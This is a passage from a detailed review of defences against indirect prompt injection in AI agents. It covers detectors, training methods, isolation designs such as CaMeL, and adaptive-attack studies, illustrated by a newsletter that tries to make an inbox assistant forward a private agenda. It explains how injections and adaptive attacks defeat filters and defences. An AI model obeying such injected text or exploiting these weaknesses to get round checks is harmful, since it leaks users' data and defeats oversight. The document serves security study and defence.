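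In tests on seven language tasks in *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), this method wrongly flagged up to 10% of harmless texts and missed up to 21% of attacks optimised by an algorithm. A model that resists injections makes a poor detector because it repeats the string even when the text contains an attack. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a model to be more easily diverted. They alternated between optimising simulated attacks against it and retraining it to stop repeating the string under those attacks while still repeating it for harmless texts.

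The resulting detector, DataSentinel, wrongly flagged at most 1% of the harmless texts for any of the seven tasks and missed almost no existing attacks. It did much worse when the attacker's task was the same kind as the user's. When both were sentiment analysis, it missed 87% of attacks adapted to it. An attacker can change a sentiment verdict by altering the text the model is judging, without adding a second instruction, so there may be nothing to divert the detector.

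DataSentinel also did poorly on unfamiliar tests. In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) report that it missed 49% of the attacks in AgentDojo. Ordinary known-answer detection missed every attack at the middle level of their own benchmark, which includes appeals to emotion and fake context. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that known-answer detection has a structural flaw that fine-tuning can't easily fix.

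### Comparing the tasks directly

Wang and colleagues proposed comparing the tasks themselves. Their detector, PromptSleuth, uses a language model to write a two-to-five-word summary of each task in the system prompt and the incoming text. The model then judges whether each incoming task is related to a permitted one. If any is unrelated, PromptSleuth reports an injection. Rewording an instruction should make little difference, because its summary should stay the same.

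| Test and detector | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, DataSentinel | 0.01% | 48.8% |
| AgentDojo, PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo, PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| PromptSleuth's benchmark, DataSentinel | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| PromptSleuth's benchmark, PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | 14.5% | 0.1% |
| PromptSleuth's benchmark, PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.1% |

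Most of the false alarms with GPT-4.1-mini occurred when the model treated part of the data as a task. GPT-5-mini avoided this, but a check took 13.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4.1-mini. The AgentDojo results are stronger evidence than those on the other benchmark, which the same researchers designed around the types of attack they had identified.

PromptSleuth can fail because it has to judge whether a request is "related" to the assistant's task. Some AgentDojo attacks got through because the user wanted the cheapest hotel and the attacker wanted the most expensive one, and both requests were to book a hotel. The inbox assistant has the same problem. If its developer describes the job as managing email, forwarding an agenda counts as related and the newsletter passes. If the developer describes it as summarising unread email, forwarding looks unrelated, even when the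 request to forward something is legitimate.

This weakness matters more as models improve. Gong and colleagues found that most of the newer models ignore nearly all injections with unrelated goals but follow far more of those that would introduce a small error into the user's own task. A detector that looks for unrelated tasks is therefore best at catching attacks that such models already ignore.

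### Results on what filters cannot do

Two theoretical papers argue that some of these failures are unavoidable. *LLM Censorship* (2023), by Glukhov and colleagues, distinguishes semantic censorship, which filters text by its meaning, from syntactic censorship, which filters it by its form. It argues that semantic censorship of a model's output is impossible if the model follows instructions well enough. A user could ask the model to answer in a code that only the two of them share, and the filter would have to judge the answer without the key.

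The paper also shows that semantic censorship can be undecidable, which means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Even a filter that judged each output correctly could fail, because a user can assemble something forbidden from several permitted answers.

These arguments assume a user who wants the forbidden content and can decode or assemble it. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker needs the agent to do something, such as send an email. The arguments also concern filters that must never be wrong. Undecidability rules out a perfect filter, but it doesn't determine how often an imperfect one fails. Programmers often find endless loops, for example, even though no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop.

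*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball and colleagues, considers filters with less computing power than the model they guard. It shows that filtering either inputs or outputs can be computationally intractable, meaning that no filter could do it in a reasonable time. Intuitively, an input can hide its meaning behind a calculation that the model can carry out but the filter can't. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and apply to filters without access to the model's internal workings. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe by leaving all the judgement to a separate filter.

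Developers often use weaker filters, mainly because small detectors are fast. InjecGuard takes about 15 milliseconds per text, while GPT-4o took nearly 8 seconds in the same comparison. Weaker models also make worse detectors in practice. In a test of PromptSleuth with 43 attacks, GPT-4.1-nano missed 44% and the larger GPT-4.1-mini missed none.

Blocking harmless prompts is a different kind of failure from the one in the proofs. Ball and colleagues show that for some models there are harmful inputs that no efficient filter can recognise. They don't show that such inputs are common, or that an ordinary email could be one. The harmless prompts that DeBERTa-v3 blocked were in plain English and easy for people to judge. Two annotators independently labelled 200 texts from the hard-benign set as harmless or not, and they agreed on 199. Better training data might fix many of these errors without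 contradicting either paper.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating censorship as a security problem and adapting established security methods to it. A rule that lets the inbox assistant send mail only to addresses the user has approved is a filter on form. It would stop the agenda from reaching the garden shop no matter how the newsletter was worded.

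## Defences that change how the model treats outside text

Unlike detectors, which try to keep bad text away from the model, these defences let the text in and try to change what the model does with it. A developer can mark outside text, train the model to ignore instructions in it, build the distinction between instructions and data into the network, or examine the network's internals to find the passage steering the model and then remove that passage. With any of these, the inbox assistant should still summarise the newsletter, but it should treat the request to forward the agenda as part of the shop's text rather than as an instruction to follow.

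### Marking outside text and restating the task

The simplest defence is to put the emails between two delimiters and tell the model in the system message that everything between them is data. An attacker can imitate fixed delimiters, so a careful developer generates new ones for each request or deletes any copies from the emails.

Delimiters mark only the edges of a text, and a passage in the middle of a long document may be thousands of tokens from either edge. Spotlighting, which researchers at Microsoft proposed in 2024, can mark the whole text. In one version, the application puts a special character between the words. In another, it converts the text into an encoding such as Base64 and tells the model how to read it. Encoded text doesn't look like a user's request, but it uses more tokens, and weaker models misread it. Spotlighting is the marking defence that Breitinger and colleagues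 cite.

Prompt sandwiching leaves the outside text unchanged and repeats the user's request after it. The repetition is meant to keep the model following the request by making it the newest text, which is thought to have the most influence. The evidence for this recency effect is mixed, so the benefit probably varies between models. An agent also needs the request repeated after every tool result.

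Marking gives the model better evidence of who wrote what, which is meant to help it decide which instructions take priority. Sandwiching is meant to increase the causal influence of the user's request. Both methods work with closed models, usually add only a few tokens, and don't depend on detecting particular wording in the attack.

But if models judge the source of text mainly by its style, as the theory of role confusion holds, they may give the marks little weight. Repeating the request helps only if the injected instruction competes with it. Some injections in Korgul and colleagues' study presented a click as part of the user's task, and a reminder of the task doesn't make such a click look out of place.

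### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

In 2024, OpenAI researchers published a training method called the "instruction hierarchy". They built examples in which lower-ranking text either fits the higher-ranking instructions or conflicts with them. If a customer asks a car dealer's bot to answer in Spanish, the request fits, and the model learns to comply. If the customer tells it to sell a car for one dollar, the model learns to answer as though it had never seen that instruction. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on data modelled on a method of this kind, and it became more resistant to injection but no more sensitive to who was speaking.

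StruQ, also from 2024, comes closest to the parameterised query that Willison had hoped for. The application puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved tokens, and strips those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples where the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it. The format is as strict as in SQL, but unlike a database, the model has to learn from examples to follow it.

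SecAlign, a successor, also shows the model what it should not do. Each example pairs a good answer g, which does the user's task, with a bad answer b, which obeys the injected instruction. Training minimises this loss:

L = −log σ(β [log(π(g | x) / π₀(g | x)) − log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x))])

Here x is the input with the injection, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

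At the start, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the inbox summary and cuts the probability of forwarding the agenda to a tenth of its original value. The bracket becomes log 2 + log 10, or about 3.0, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.55. Most of that drop comes from making the forwarding response less likely. The formula doesn't specify how the model should tell the injected instruction from the user's, so the model can lower the loss by using any cue that works on the training examples, including a familiar style of attack.

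These methods directly change how much priority the model gives to instructions in outside text. Test results suggest that they still depend partly on recognising familiar wording, although in principle they don't need to. When Gong and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign, the version for Meta's Llama models, it resisted injected instructions that pursued unrelated goals far better than those that introduced small errors into the user's own task. In Liu and colleagues' study, its smaller version did much worse on full papers than on abstracts.

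Only someone who can change a model's parameters can use such training. It also causes problems for users who want an agent to follow some outside text. For example, a model that has thoroughly learned to ignore instructions in data will ignore a README that a programmer expected it to follow.

### Building the distinction into the network

Before the first layer, a model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "forward" normally gets the same embedding in a user's request as in a newsletter, so the model has to use the surrounding tokens to tell the two uses apart. ASIDE, a design from 2025, gives every token two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. It makes the data version by splitting the instruction embedding into pairs of numbers and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). This rotates each pair by a right angle, so the two embeddings are perpendicular.

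The rotation adds no parameters, but developers have to fine-tune the model to read the rotated words. After that, the rotation marks every word of the newsletter as data. The shop controls the words but not the rotation, so it can't write anything that enters the network as an instruction embedding. ASIDE reports that its models separate instructions from data much better without losing performance. They also resist standard injections better, even though their training contained no attacks, which is some evidence that the defence doesn't rely on familiar wording.

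An unforgeable mark gives the network reliable information about where text came from, but it does not determine which instruction the model will obey, because later layers may still respond to a passage that sounds like a user. Dividing text into only instructions and data is also coarse. If the user has told the assistant to do whatever a colleague asks, the colleague's email is partly instruction and partly data. Outside text that a user pastes into a chat is wrongly marked as instruction unless the application detects it.

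Another design adds cross-attention to the system prompt. The model computes a separate set of attention shares over that prompt alone, then combines the result with the result of attention over the rest of the context. In the earlier two-token example, neither the attacker's token nor any amount of harmless filler outside the system prompt would change the instruction's 88% share.

This guarantees the system prompt a share of attention, but attention share is the sense of weight that least explains why models obey instructions. The outside text still shapes the hidden states that produce the queries, and the network has to learn how much to rely on each route. The design also protects only the system prompt. The inbox user's request for a summary would remain in the ordinary context with the newsletter, unless the developer also gave the user's messages a protected route. Like ASIDE, the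 design is an option mainly for companies that build models.

### Finding the passage that steers the model

PISanitizer and AgentWatcher leave the main model unchanged and use attention to locate the injected text. PISanitizer deliberately has a model follow any instructions in the outside text, records which tokens draw the most attention, and deletes them before passing the rest to the main model. Attackers face a trade-off because an instruction that compels models more strongly should also stand out more in this trial run. The method is meant for long documents, where a detector can easily miss a one-sentence injection.

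If the inbox assistant proposes to forward the agenda, AgentWatcher traces that proposal back to the few passages that contributed most to it. It gives only those passages to a second language model, which applies written rules about what counts as an injection. The second model therefore reads a paragraph of the newsletter instead of the whole inbox.

Both tools use attention share as a sign of causal influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' results support this, provided one has learned which heads to use. Kawasaki and Lee's results give reason for caution, because the heads that attend less to the user's instruction during simple attacks often attend more to it during attacks on agents. The search doesn't rely on stock phrases, but AgentWatcher's second model still has to judge the wording of the text the search finds.

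Cases are harder when a text's influence on the model doesn't match its authority. A bank record with Alice's account number strongly influences a legitimate payment. Directions in a README ought to influence a coding agent, but PISanitizer would tend to delete them because its trial run is designed to follow every kind of instruction. Conversely, a false meeting time may do damage without either tool detecting an instruction. Both tools also need an extra run of a model whose internals they can read. If the main model is closed, they have to use a stand-in, which may not be vulnerable to the same texts.

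### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers usually test a defence on attacks that existed before it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested twelve defences with attacks that programs or people repeatedly adjusted based on the results. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the defences were designed mainly to stop jailbreaks, and attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The other ten were designed to stop prompt injection, and the table covers nine of them.

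| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains on a separate data channel | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on good and bad answers | 96% |
| ProtectAI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Trained detectors | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard) | Trained detector | 71% |
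| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Spotlighting and sandwiching had kept the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks as low as 1%, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Most of the twelve defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. So a near-perfect score on a fixed set of attacks was almost no use for predicting how the same defence would do against someone trying to beat it.

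MELON tests whether outside text caused a tool call, without examining the text's wording. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call, the outside text was probably responsible. This check still depends on the injected text triggering the same call in both runs. Automated attacks beat MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of how it worked.

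The tenth defence was DataSentinel, a detector that checks whether a text diverts a model from repeating a secret string. Nasr and colleagues tried to make the model do spam detection instead of sentiment analysis, and the reverse. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model, and the detector never stopped the attack. DataSentinel has a known weakness when the attacker's task is the same kind as the original, but that doesn't explain this result because the two tasks were different.

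The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on sandwiching and 69 on MELON, as well as 123 in the strictest setting for detectors. These are counts, so they don't show which defence was hardest to beat. The researchers also compared the automated attack with the human participants on a subset of scenarios. The automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants succeeded in every scenario, though a scenario counted as broken if anyone in a large group succeeded.

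These attacks may be harder to carry out against an inbox assistant. The attackers had large computing budgets, and the program attacking the detectors saw the detectors' confidence scores after each attempt. The garden shop gets no such feedback from a stranger's inbox, though it could practise on its own copy of the assistant. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken and did not study how hard it was.

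The experiment also used models from 2025 or earlier, and ASIDE, PISanitizer and AgentWatcher were not among the twelve defences tested. We therefore don't know whether these three would have survived. ASIDE in particular works in a way that none of the twelve did.

Nasr and colleagues note that, in image recognition research, training a model to withstand a fixed set of attacks has not protected it from new ones. Generating new attacks during training, as the model changes, has made models robust, but only against the kinds of attack included in the training.

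### Training against an attacker that adapts

Google had already moved in that direction. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind continually attacks its own models. In their main scenario, the agent's context holds private information, and the attacker wants it to call a function that sends this information out. The attacker knows neither the information nor exactly what the user will ask, so a single injected text x has to work across many conversations. Its score on N practice conversations is

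(1/N) Σ_i A(M(u_i, d_i, x), d_i)

where u_i is a user's request, d_i is some invented private information, M is the model's output, and A is 1 if the output contains the right function call with the information in it and 0 otherwise. What counts in the end is how often the text works on conversations that the attacker has not practised on. Google concentrates on such general-purpose attacks because an attacker can write one cheaply and use it on many people at once.

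Some more capable models were easier to attack because they followed instructions more faithfully, including injected ones. Weak models sometimes resisted only because they couldn't do what the attacker wanted, and Shi and colleagues warn against mistaking that for security. Many defences that did well on Google's fixed tests failed against slightly changed attacks.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks. Shi and colleagues report that this made the model harder to attack with no noticeable loss on other tasks, whereas earlier research had often found that such training damages a model's ordinary abilities. They still want defences at every layer of the system around the model, because nobody can list every possible attack and formal guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings.

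The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of models that learn to resist it. GPT-Red earns a reward for each genuine failure it causes. The defenders are rewarded for both resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they can't do well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

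OpenAI gave this training about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red found successful indirect injections against GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human testers did. After practising in simulation, it also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained against GPT-Red, had one-sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest direct injection test as the best model from four months earlier.

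An automated attacker used in training can still keep finding similar attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden tested two automated attack tools on one small model, Qwen3-4B. The more productive tool succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained a separate version of the model on each collection, then tested both versions against three attacks that neither had seen.

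The larger collection gave the weaker defence. Under the worst of the three attacks, the model trained on it failed 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one. Chance could produce a gap of eight tasks, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. Their explanation is that once a tool finds a trick that works, it reuses it in new words, and the checks meant to force variety measure only the wording, so the model sees thousands of versions of a few attacks. Keyword lists have the same weakness because they also check only the wording.

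Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for techniques it has not used before. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves what the user wanted. This check doesn't depend on spotting an attack, and a sensible assistant would keep the agenda private for much the same reason. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo. Attackers who had around 250 tries to revise their text succeeded on at most four of the 40 hard tasks (10%) on each of three models. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be above 20%.

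The agent remained useful after the training, completing 64.95% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 61.86% before (both figures are for Qwen3-4B). By contrast, an agent protected by PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of users' tasks under one attack, because the detector threw away the documents along with the injections.

### What current models withstand

Companies now publish injection results with most new models, usually in a document called a system card. The figures are hard to compare, mainly because attackers get different numbers of attempts. For Claude, they include these:

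| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
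| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan, a security firm, may have changed its test between Opus 4.5 and the later models, so the drop from 33.6% after ten attempts to 2.0% after fifteen could overstate the progress. It is safer to compare only the three models that had 15 attempts, and among them the rate fell by more than half.

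If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had succeeded independently with a probability of 4.7%, attacks would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some situations evidently resist attack far better than others, and persistence helps less there than the simple formula predicts. Opus 4.6 shows this more starkly. At 17.8% per attempt, almost every case should have had a successful attack within 200 attempts, yet about a fifth had none. With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, attacks succeeded in 57.1% of cases within 200 attempts.

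How well a model resists prompt injection depends heavily on where the agent works. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. Digital Applied (2026) reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tests, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The significance of the 0.41% figure depends on what it counts. If it is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, the model was very hard to beat. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time.

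Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rates Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to earlier models when attacked during agent tasks, with the best result up to then on Gray Swan's benchmark. An outside review, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, concludes that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had presented this under a reassuring headline. Both assessments can be true if results improved on some tests and worsened on others.

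With Auto Mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Auto Mode scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the cheaper Sonnet 5. Rehberger bypassed Auto Mode in Claude Code in August, though his method may not count as prompt injection.

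OpenAI reports direct and indirect injection separately, and its models fail more often on indirect injection, the kind an agent faces when it reads email. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and had higher failure rates when the text came through tools and outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect, which means one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with roughly one indirect attack in 35.

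The newest models appear in an independent comparison. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from a security company, adds injections to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its attacks are based on ones that the company's researchers found in real systems, and they aim at serious harm such as data theft or ransomware. A selection of the results:

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
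|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor labels these results "k=5", which presumably means five runs of each test. The attacks come from a pipeline that fits known attack chains to new tasks, which suggests that every model faced the same attacks. If so, the rates measure how models handle realistic injections, but not how they would fare against an attacker who adjusts the text after each failure. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them effective.

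The table supports the claim in OpenAI's *Safety Overview* that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also shows that a good score against one attacker doesn't guarantee a good score against another. GPT-5.6 Sol had trained against GPT-Red and resisted almost all of its direct attacks, but it failed a third of PromptArmor's tests.

Attack success rates against Opus 5 also vary widely, from 2.0% in Gray Swan's test to 10.0% in PromptArmor's and 19.2% for Gong and colleagues' error-seeking attacks. Because the rate depends so much on the test, no single one of these numbers is a good measure of the model's overall resistance to prompt injection.

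### Is a lower rate worth having?

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Few security measures are perfect, and a defence can still be useful if it cuts the share of injections a model follows from 30% to 2%. How useful it is depends mostly on who is attacking.

The case for these defences is strongest against attackers who don't adapt. Surveys of the open web found mostly crude, copied injections, though their search methods favoured finding those. If an agent reads 1,000 such texts in a year, cutting the success rate from 10% to 2% reduces successful attacks from 100 to 20, which is a large benefit even without a guarantee of safety. Defences also make an attack take more work, which is the benefit that Shi and colleagues claim for them. An attacker who needs 250 attempts and a copy of the product will not bother with a low-value target such as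 a meeting agenda.

A determined attacker can undo much of the gain from these defences by trying repeatedly. If the success rate per attempt falls from 5% to 1%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Attacks take many more attempts in some situations, as they did with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but an attacker who chooses the target will look for situations where fewer are needed.

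An average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. If 100 different injections are each sent to 1,000 inboxes and 1% succeed overall, each injection might work in ten inboxes, or one might work in all 1,000 while the other 99 never work. In the second case, an attacker who finds the right text can compromise all 1,000 inboxes at once. Google emphasises general-purpose attacks because of this danger, which most published success rates can't rule out.

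Users and developers will reasonably trust a safer model with more. If the attacks' success rate falls to a fifth of what it was and the assistant starts handling ten times as many emails without asking anyone, the number of successful attacks doubles.

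## Defences that limit what an injected instruction can do

A developer can also assume that the assistant will sometimes follow an injected instruction, and build the application to limit the harm. An assistant with no tool for sending mail can't forward the agenda, even if it tries to follow the instruction in the newsletter. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this approach.

Such a defence doesn't have to recognise an injection, but as Ma and colleagues point out, it needs a clear specification of what the agent is meant to do. That specification is hard to write for an assistant that people use for all kinds of tasks.

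### CaMeL and the inbox

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and stores its results under names such as "email-summary-1". The privileged model can use such a name to have a summary shown to the user without reading it.

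Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) develops this idea into a working system. If the user asks for a summary of the day's unread email, the privileged model writes a short program from that request alone. The program fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them and shows the user the result. The privileged model finishes the program before any model reads an email, and the program contains no call to the forwarding tool. The newsletter's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which may obey it but can only write text.

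A harder request is to forward the agenda to a new team member whose address is in the colleague's email. Now the program has to forward something, and the address has to come from outside text:

| Step | What happens | What CaMeL records or checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The privileged model writes the program | The user's request is trusted |
| 2 | The program fetches the emails | Their text is untrusted |
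| 3 | The quarantined model extracts the address | The address derives from the emails, so it is untrusted too |
| 4 | The program tries to forward the agenda | The policy allows forwarding only to trusted recipients |
| 5 | The program forwards the agenda or stops | An unknown recipient needs the user's approval |

At step 3, the newsletter could lead the quarantined model to return the shop's address. Willison's original design would then have sent the agenda there, a flaw that CaMeL's designers pointed out. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains their remedy. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which others. Each value carries labels, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels before each tool call.

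The policies are small functions that inspect a tool call and its arguments, then allow or deny the call and give a reason. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises them as "temporally local". For instance, a rule that checks each payment separately could miss a series of small payments that add up to a large one.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same model without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. These figures come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that no attack of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. The drop of seven percentage points is small, but AgentDojo suits CaMeL unusually well because only 6 of the benchmark's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something, according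 to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, which Ma and colleagues also used, require such replanning. Each also includes a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. They tested CaMeL and three other systems. Before the agent starts, Tool Filter removes the tools a task doesn't seem to need. Progent checks each tool call against rules that it can update along the way. DRIFT makes a plan and then checks whether departures from it are acceptable.

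| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks, so its security there was no use to anyone. This result follows almost directly from how the benchmark was built, because a program written in advance can't include a step that only becomes apparent later. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, though asking might have let CaMeL complete some tasks in ordinary use. The benchmark doesn't measure what share of real requests CaMeL would fail, which depends on how often people ask for things that nobody can plan in advance.

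CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less in newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests applied no policies on data, so these drops reflect only the effect of planning in advance.

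Policies can reduce task completion much more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two recent models. Turning policies on reduced the completion rate from 67% with one model and 71% with the other to 37.5% with both. The drop is large, but the margins of error are wide because there were only 16 different tasks.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to plan for, because the privileged model can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a plan with a branch for every situation it could foresee. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 of the test tasks. An isolated agent that used Claude to read the screen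 solved 28% of those on the first attempt and 57% within five.

### Letting only restricted data through

CaMeL's privileged model receives no information from outside text, so it can't do tasks that require a decision based on that text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this rule. It lets the quarantined model pass information to the privileged model, but only as whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values, or choices from a list the developer has written. The developer also keeps any list of passed values short, because a long series of numbers could spell out a message.

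In their shopping agent, the quarantined model reads each product review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged model sees only the median of each rating and the number of reviews. An attacker who takes complete control of the quarantined model can only choose among 11 × 11 = 121 possible results for each review, none of which is an instruction.

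The privileged model never receives the attacker's text, so it can't treat that text as the user's, and the text's wording and position in the context window have no direct effect on it. Wording and position can still affect which numbers the quarantined model returns. An injected instruction in a review could make that model give a bad product a 10, although the median limits how much a single review can change the result.

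Jacob and colleagues also built a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent. The calendar agent's quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of fixed time slots. The bug-fixing agent's quarantined model reads a bug report and returns a category, the numbers of the suspect files and the relevant line numbers.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
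|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design. The shopping and calendar agents lost no successes because ratings and time slots contained all the information they needed. The bug fixer lost a third of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to bug reports containing explanations that a category or line number can't convey. They also had to test considerably to find a suitable set of values for the bug fixer.

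An inbox assistant built this way could sort emails by type and urgency, and show the user a summary that the privileged model never reads. But it couldn't work through a colleague's to-do list or follow the directions in a README, because the privileged model would have to read the original text.

### Permissions, sandboxes and outgoing connections

Least privilege is a simpler defence that doesn't require a second model. It means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An assistant that only summarises email, for example, needs only permission to read it. Breitinger and colleagues observe that an attack on a read-only model can corrupt only its conclusions, whereas an attack on a model that can write files, run programs or reach the network can also affect its surroundings.

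The same principle can guide the design of a whole application. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Their designs prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. Agents lose some of their appeal as a result, but a company that wants help with refunds may not need an agent that can do anything else.

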